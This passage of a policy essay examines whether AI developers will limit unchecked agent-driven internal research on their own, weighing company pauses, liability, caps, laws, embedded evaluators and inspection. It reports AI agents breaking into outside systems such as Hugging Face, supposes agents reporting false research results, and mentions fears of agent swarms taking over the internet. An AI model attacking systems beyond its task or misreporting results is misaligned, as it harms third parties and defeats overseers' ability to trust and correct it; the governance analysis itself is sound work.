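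Under the rule for doubtful cases, the activity stops when people are short of time, whereas changes went ahead at the business-software company that bypassed its reviewers. A shortage of oversight would therefore slow the work, as the self-enforcing view predicts. But the rule applies only to what the detectors flag, and OpenAI's own staff have to carry it out. Suppose the number of agents grows until the system raises a hundred such alerts a day. At half an hour each, one day's alerts would take every team 50 hours, or more than six working days. The company would then have to hire more staff, halt a lot of legitimate research, or raise the threshold for an alert, which it sets itself.

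For everything else, oversight now takes mostly computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, that would cut the monitored work by about a sixth. Lermen cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, and a company growing at that rate would make up the loss in less than two months. The monitoring may be a good safeguard, but it slows research only a little.

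### Whether the halts support the self-enforcing view

The case for that view is stronger than sceptics might have expected. Two competing companies stopped valuable work in the same summer, though no law required it, and OpenAI said that meeting its new standards had incurred "great cost and delays to frontier research". It restarted its largest run only after putting new requirements in place. Anthropic's April freeze went further, because it came before any of the incidents that later became public.

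The case for the opposing reading is that each halt came only after something had gone wrong. In April the damage was mainly to Anthropic's own models. In July it also affected organisations that had no say in the tests, and Anthropic suspects that flawed environments that remained after its freeze were partly to blame. If so, the company stopped when it hit its limit, added checks and started again, but was still using work that its checks had wrongly passed. A limit of this kind corrects mistakes that a developer can see and survive, but gives little protection against mistakes that it can neither see nor survive.

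The halts were also narrow. OpenAI's two-week pause covered its latest models meant for release, and other research could use much of the computing power freed by its restrictions on Astra. The pause also delayed safety research, which had to wait for secure computers like the other paused work, although OpenAI gave it priority. Most of the halted work resumed within weeks. A short pause doesn't necessarily show carelessness, since the company may have fixed the problem, but outsiders had to take its word for that.

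The summer's pauses all began because agents had attacked real systems, not because research results had gone unread. The remedy was stronger containment and better monitoring, and a developer could adopt both while still using findings that nobody had verified. Only the April freeze was a direct response to a backlog of checking. That makes it the strongest single piece of evidence for the self-enforcing view, and it concerned a kind of error that shows up in the developer's own product within months.

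The pauses also don't show what either company would have done if its rival had raced ahead, because both had suffered similar incidents and slowed down at about the same time. Anthropic itself treats its halts as only half of what it needs. In its August post, it distinguishes a company's own choices of safety over speed from processes that guard the whole field against a race, and says that the latter require coordination between government and industry.

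## What rules could add, and when they would bind

Anthropic's call for coordination between government and industry does not specify what kind of limit would hold developers back. An imposed limit has to work when developers would gain from breaking it, so it matters who enforces it and what a developer loses by ignoring it.

| Kind of limit | Who enforces it | What happens when breaking it pays |
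|---|---|---|
| A company's own commitment | Its managers and board | The company can rewrite the commitment |
| Liability, often with insurance | Courts, once a victim sues; insurers, through their prices | The company pays if the victim can prove the case |
| A legal duty | A regulator | The company faces a fine or an order to stop, if the regulator finds out |
| An agreement among developers or states | The other parties | The others may stop complying too |

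A company's own commitment is the weakest of these, because the company decides whether to keep it and would gain from breaking it. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause once it expected rivals to carry on. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes that a company work out how fast it can advance safely and commit not to go faster. The commitment would lapse if keeping it meant falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. This exception makes the commitment easier to adopt, but it also removes the limit during a race.

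Developers could instead agree among themselves to slow down, each knowing that the others may speed up again if it cheats. But competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), the essay that began his campaign for slower progress, acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

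### Making the developer pay for harm to others

Liability leaves the choice with the developer but changes what each option costs. In Catalini and colleagues' model, a firm that must pay for more of the damage raises its verification budget. They recommend liability rules that make firms bear the cost of rare disasters, so that careless firms don't outcompete safe ones.

The effect of liability depends on how much of the harm victims can recover. In the earlier example, a result has a 2% chance of being wrong, an error costs the developer 3,000 and other people 50,000, and a check costs 400. Without liability, the developer skips the check. If victims recover a quarter of their losses on average, an error costs the developer 15,500, and the average loss from skipping is 310, so it still skips. If they recover half, the average loss is 560, so it checks. Checking becomes worthwhile for the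 developer once victims recover more than 34%.

Unchecked research could easily fall below that. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim could tell what had happened and who was responsible. It would be much harder to trace harm from a released model back to an unchecked experiment from two years earlier. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so a disaster costing ten times its assets gives it no more financial reason to be careful than one that would just bankrupt it.

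Insurance can spread large losses, and Catalini and colleagues expect firms to sell guarantees on the work of AI agents. Insurance helps only if the insurer can see whether the developer checks. In the same example, unchecked work does outsiders an average of 1,000 in damage per result. If victims recovered all of it and an insurer charged that much for unchecked work and nothing for checked work, the developer would gain 580 per result by checking and lose 80 by skipping. If the insurer couldn't tell the difference and charged the same premium for both, the developer would again do better by skipping, by 340 per result.

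The liability standard matters too. Amodei, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wants companies to be liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with AI legislation. Under this standard, a company that took reasonable care owes nothing, even if its check missed the error. If a court accepted a reviewer's signature as reasonable care, the signature would save the developer an average of 1,000 per result, even if the reviewer had read nothing. Under strict liability, the developer would pay no matter how much care it took, so only checks that catch errors would save it money. Amodei thinks liability isn't enough without regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees.

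### A cap on unchecked work

Catalini and colleagues also describe a cap on how much work a firm's agents may do. Unlike liability, a cap would apply however profitable it was to go beyond it:

maximum agent work = risk budget / (misaligned share × unchecked share)

The risk budget is the amount of damage that society, or whoever sets the cap, will tolerate. The misaligned share is the fraction of the agents' work that departs from what people intended. If the budget is 10, the misaligned share is 20% and the unchecked share is 50%, the cap is 10 / (0.2 × 0.5) = 100 units. If the firm halves the unchecked share to 25%, the cap doubles to 200.

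But halving the unchecked share at the larger volume takes three times as much checking. The firm checks 50 units out of 100, and must check 150 out of 200. It leaves 50 units unchecked both times, because a fifth of those are misaligned, which uses up the budget of 10. The cap therefore limits unchecked work, and a firm that wants to do more has to check every additional unit. The self-enforcing limit is supposed to work the same way, but under the cap the firm can't decide that skipping a check is worth the risk.

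Someone also has to estimate the misaligned share, and the developer has most of the evidence. If a regulator accepts an estimate of 10% when the true figure is 20%, it will allow 100 unchecked units, and the damage will be twice the budget. Catalini and colleagues wrote about the work that firms deploy. Applying the cap to research inside an AI company would also require counting results that agents pass to one another and that never leave the company.

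### What existing rules reach

By the end of November 2026 the United States had no federal law of this kind. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that legislation had largely stalled. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but President Trump has rejected calls for regulation and could veto a bill.

Some states have gone further. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as transparency bills, all of which Anthropic backed. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Lawfare notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Transparency rules help outsiders see what a developer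 does, but a developer could leave most of its research results unchecked and still publish an accurate account of its practices.

These rules cover only part of what happens inside a company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with the California law and the European Union's AI Act, covers models OpenAI has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, and only for the risk that a model gets around the people or systems overseeing it. That risk would not include an agent that follows every instruction but reports a false research result.

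Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, sounds closer to a duty to review. It requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and policing, to design them so that people can understand, override and stop them while they are in use. The Act doesn't cover research and development on a system before its release, so the article doesn't require anyone to check the experiments behind the next model. Lawmakers have also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

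The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more of what happens inside the laboratory but has no legal force. Trump and the heads of six companies signed it in September, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The companies committed to monitoring their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to preventing them from hacking other systems. An internal team, an outside auditor and a committee of the board check that these controls work. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no common method of testing and that the government doesn't appoint the auditor. A company with weak controls could therefore pass an audit if they worked as intended. The controls also concern how models behave, so a company could meet every commitment without anyone reading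 its agents' research.

### Proposals that would reach internal research

Amodei has asked for increasingly strong rules over the year. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his June 2026 essay, he called for outside experts to test powerful models for four dangers, one of them automated research that could speed up the other three. The Decoder reports that under his proposal a government agency could then block or withdraw a model, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration inspects aircraft before they enter service. For automated research, a test before release may come too late, and a model that stays inside the company, like Anthropic's Model 2, may never be tested.

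His September essay proposed that each company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, as banking supervisors sometimes have in the banks they oversee. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and OpenAI followed. Six researchers from METR have had such access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

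Evaluators can show whether a company keeps a limit, but somebody still has to set one. If a company has never promised to have people check its agents' findings, evaluators have no promise to verify. They could still report that nobody checks, which outsiders can't find out now. Mowshowitz thinks the companies are doing some good by letting evaluators in, but that they aren't giving them the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

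In November Amodei outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. Punto Informatico describes the last as a halt to development when models pass certain thresholds. The speed limit would restrict internal research most directly. For 60 to 90 days after finishing a new frontier model, a company could not use it to improve the capabilities of later ones.

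An invented example shows when such a wait matters. Suppose a company needs 180 days to build its next model with the help of its old one, and its new model would make that work either two or ten times faster. During the wait, the old model continues the work at the same speed as before.

| Gain from using the new model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 90 days | 97 days | 120 days | 135 days |
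| Ten times as fast | 18 days | 31 days | 72 days | 99 days |

If the new model doubles the speed, the 90-day wait makes the project take 50% longer. If it multiplies the speed by ten, the project takes more than five times as long as it would without the wait. The rule hardly slows research while AI contributes little to it, and binds when AI does most of it. A regulator also wouldn't have to judge which results people have checked. But the rule doesn't require anyone to check results during the wait, and the old model can keep producing unread work. The company and its regulator would have to agree on which uses improve capabilities, and a better method of training a model to follow instructions might improve both its safety and its usefulness.

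Anthropic's experience is some evidence that a delay can give developers time for checking. The company postponed pre-training, the first long stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says this let it move people to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems, according to The Straits Times. These were faults in its systems, not doubtful research results, but the same staff could not have fixed them while preparing the training run. Amodei also argues that delay is more useful now than in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive or attack anyone and researchers would have had little to study.

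In September, OpenAI instead called for developers to make a safety case before frontier training runs continue. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, open to challenge, that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. Engineers have long used safety cases in industries where failures can kill people. OpenAI's proposal would move the argument from deployment to the middle of development.

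A developer can now go ahead unless someone finds a reason to stop, but a required safety case would make it wait until it had a convincing reason to go ahead. If its staff couldn't verify enough to make the argument, the run would stop. The result would resemble the limit that the self-enforcing view predicts, but it would also apply to a developer willing to take the risk. Much would depend on who judged the argument. METR found that Anthropic's case about the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the right conclusion on evidence that didn't establish it, and a company judging its own safety case might well have accepted the argument anyway.

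In the same month, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI wanted Congress to adopt mandatory safety requirements that depend on a model's capabilities, and would support state laws in the meantime.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter asks government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, as quoted in *How to pace the US frontier* by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A government could grant that request without slowing anyone down. The AI Futures Project takes pacing to mean controlling when developers in a country, or in the whole world, build AI above a given level of capability. Such a rule would cover internal research, because it would apply when a company built the model.

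| Measure | Legal force at the end of November 2026 | Effect on unchecked internal research |
|---|---|---|
| State transparency laws | Binding on large companies once in force | Some disclosure, but no required amount of checking |
| EU human-oversight article | Binding from December 2027 at the earliest | None |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Monitoring of models in training, not of research results |
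| Testing before release | Proposal | Little, if the developer keeps the model to itself |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary | Outsiders can see it and report it |
| Wait before using a new model in research | Proposal; Anthropic has a 14-day version | Delay, without a duty to check |
| Safety case during training | Proposal | Stops a run until the developer can justify it |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Request to governments | None until governments use the tools |

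### When a review becomes a signature

None of these measures simply requires a person to review every result. Such a rule would be easy to write and to satisfy on paper. Suppose agents produce 1,000 pull requests a week, automatic tests settle 200, and reviewers have 20 hours, enough to spend half an hour on each of 40 others. If the law requires a person to approve all 800 that the tests didn't settle, each gets a minute and a half. The share of pull requests checked rises from 24% to 100%, but the reviewers have no more time than before. They might catch fewer errors, because they could no longer spend half an hour on each of the riskiest pull requests.

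Written reports can become a formality too. Mowshowitz doubts that a law could require risk reports that a determined company would find hard to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 but treats another, its Responsible Scaling Policy, as the real one. He has similar doubts about mandatory tests and audits, though he supports both.

A better rule would measure whether reviews work. An auditor could estimate the reviewers' catch rate with planted errors, and count a review that catches half of them as half a check. A company that approved 800 changes in 20 hours would be credited with very little checking. Under a cap on unchecked work, it would have to slow its agents, find better checks or hire more reviewers. Reviewers would probably learn to recognise planted errors, so the auditor would have to keep inventing new ones. Article 14 of the EU Act at least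 acknowledges that reviews can fail, since it requires that overseers be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on a machine.

### Whether a rule in one country hands over the lead

A national law would bind every developer in the country, so none would have to fear falling behind domestic competitors by obeying it, but it would not bind developers abroad. Suppose the leading American company is nine months ahead of a foreign rival, and a compulsory wait adds 45 days to each new model. If nothing else changes, the rival catches up after six models.

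Amodei accepts this concern and considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants export controls on chips and stronger protection against model theft so that America can slow down without losing its lead, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei allows for. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, also considers China too far behind for pacing to endanger America's lead.

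If they are right, there is limited room for a national rule, and nobody can be sure how much. The lead may also depend partly on the leader's pace. A rival that copies the leader's published methods and released models would slow down when the leader did, but one with its own ideas would not. The AI Futures Project earlier published a plan that began with international coordination, but now thinks it may be good to start with domestic regulation.

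The prospects for an international agreement were poor in September. Romero reports that Trump refused to slow down, and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI through "regulatory monopolies". In the trust game, the United States and China would each have to believe that the other would comply, but each had just said publicly that it suspected the other or meant to win.

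### Whether an inspector could tell

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes 28 methods governments could use to check that developers obey limits on research. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed an international halt, so the paper deals with banned research rather than research that lacks review, but many of the difficulties are the same for both.

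Small experiments are the hardest to detect. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with computing power equal to fewer than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. No one knows how to find every cluster of that size. But a developer needs many more chips to find out which methods still work at scale. An inspector who watched only the large runs would miss the early work but would still see the methods being tested at scale before they went into a leading model.

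For known companies, Scher suggests permanent auditors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. AI systems could also screen all of a company's code and experiment records and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets. But inspectors would have to confirm that the company submitted its real code, and the system would have to resist tricks and sabotage. Five or more employees from different divisions could also sign regular statements that the company is complying. Lying would then be riskier because any of them might confess, but employees could still sign in good faith about work they haven't seen.

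Whistleblowers could expose what records leave out. The model Scher uses is a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Whistleblowing depends on employees knowing what the company does, and fewer will know as AI agents take over the research. However, Scher points out that monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring staff.

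Inspectors also have limited time, and six people can't read the output of thousands of agents. They can, however, check whether reviews took place by sampling. If a company has skipped a required review on 5% of its results, a random sample of 60 will include at least one skipped case about 95% of the time, whether the company produces a thousand results or a million. Judging the quality of the reviews takes much longer, because the inspectors have to redo some of them. Sampling also works only if the company's records are complete.

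### Whether the rule is needed at all

If limited oversight already slows developers, a duty to check would seem redundant. Where errors mainly hurt the developer, it could also be harmful. In the earlier example, a developer whose results were right 95% of the time gained 50 per result by skipping the check. A law requiring the check would eliminate that gain and take a reviewer away from work where a mistake could hurt the public.

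This is a good argument against requiring review of everything, but not against rules for work that could do serious harm outside the company. If a developer would have checked such work anyway, the rule adds little beyond paperwork. Open-ended research papers written by agents don't need such a rule at present, because they aren't good enough for anyone to want to use them. A rule makes more sense for a training change that raises every score but makes a model's reasoning unreadable.

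### What it means that developers ask for limits

A law that made everyone check would not benefit developers in the self-enforcing game, because they would all check anyway. In the racing game, it would raise each developer's payoff from 2 to 3, and in the trust game it would assure each developer that the other will check. Taken at face value, the requests from Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that neither company expects the limit to hold by itself.

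However, they are asking mainly because of catastrophic risks. Amodei wrote his September essay after AI had begun to speed up its own development and agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. Because these are harms to the public, his request is weak evidence about whether Anthropic would use an unchecked research result that could hurt only Anthropic.

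The companies may have other motives. Romero lists marketing before a share sale as one possible reading of Amodei's essay, though he prefers to take its argument at face value. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes the tension between warning about the race and raising money to compete in it. Anthropic has since listed its shares. A rule that slowed every company equally would also keep them in the same order, which benefits whoever is ahead. Small companies may find compliance harder, and Lawfare reports that startups dispute the claim that revenue thresholds protect them. Companies also risk little by asking for a law that the president would probably veto.

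Saanya Ojha, in *Dario’s Treebeard Problem*, replies that Amodei made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead, so they can't simply be a way to protect Anthropic's lead. Some of his proposals would also slow the leader most. In the invented example, a 90-day wait adds 81 days for a company whose new model makes research ten times faster and 45 days for one whose model doubles the speed. But Anthropic's own 14-day wait would add only 13 and 7 days.

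According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk also endorsed Amodei's call, adding that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. A company could do so and still let its agents build each new model on results that nobody had checked.
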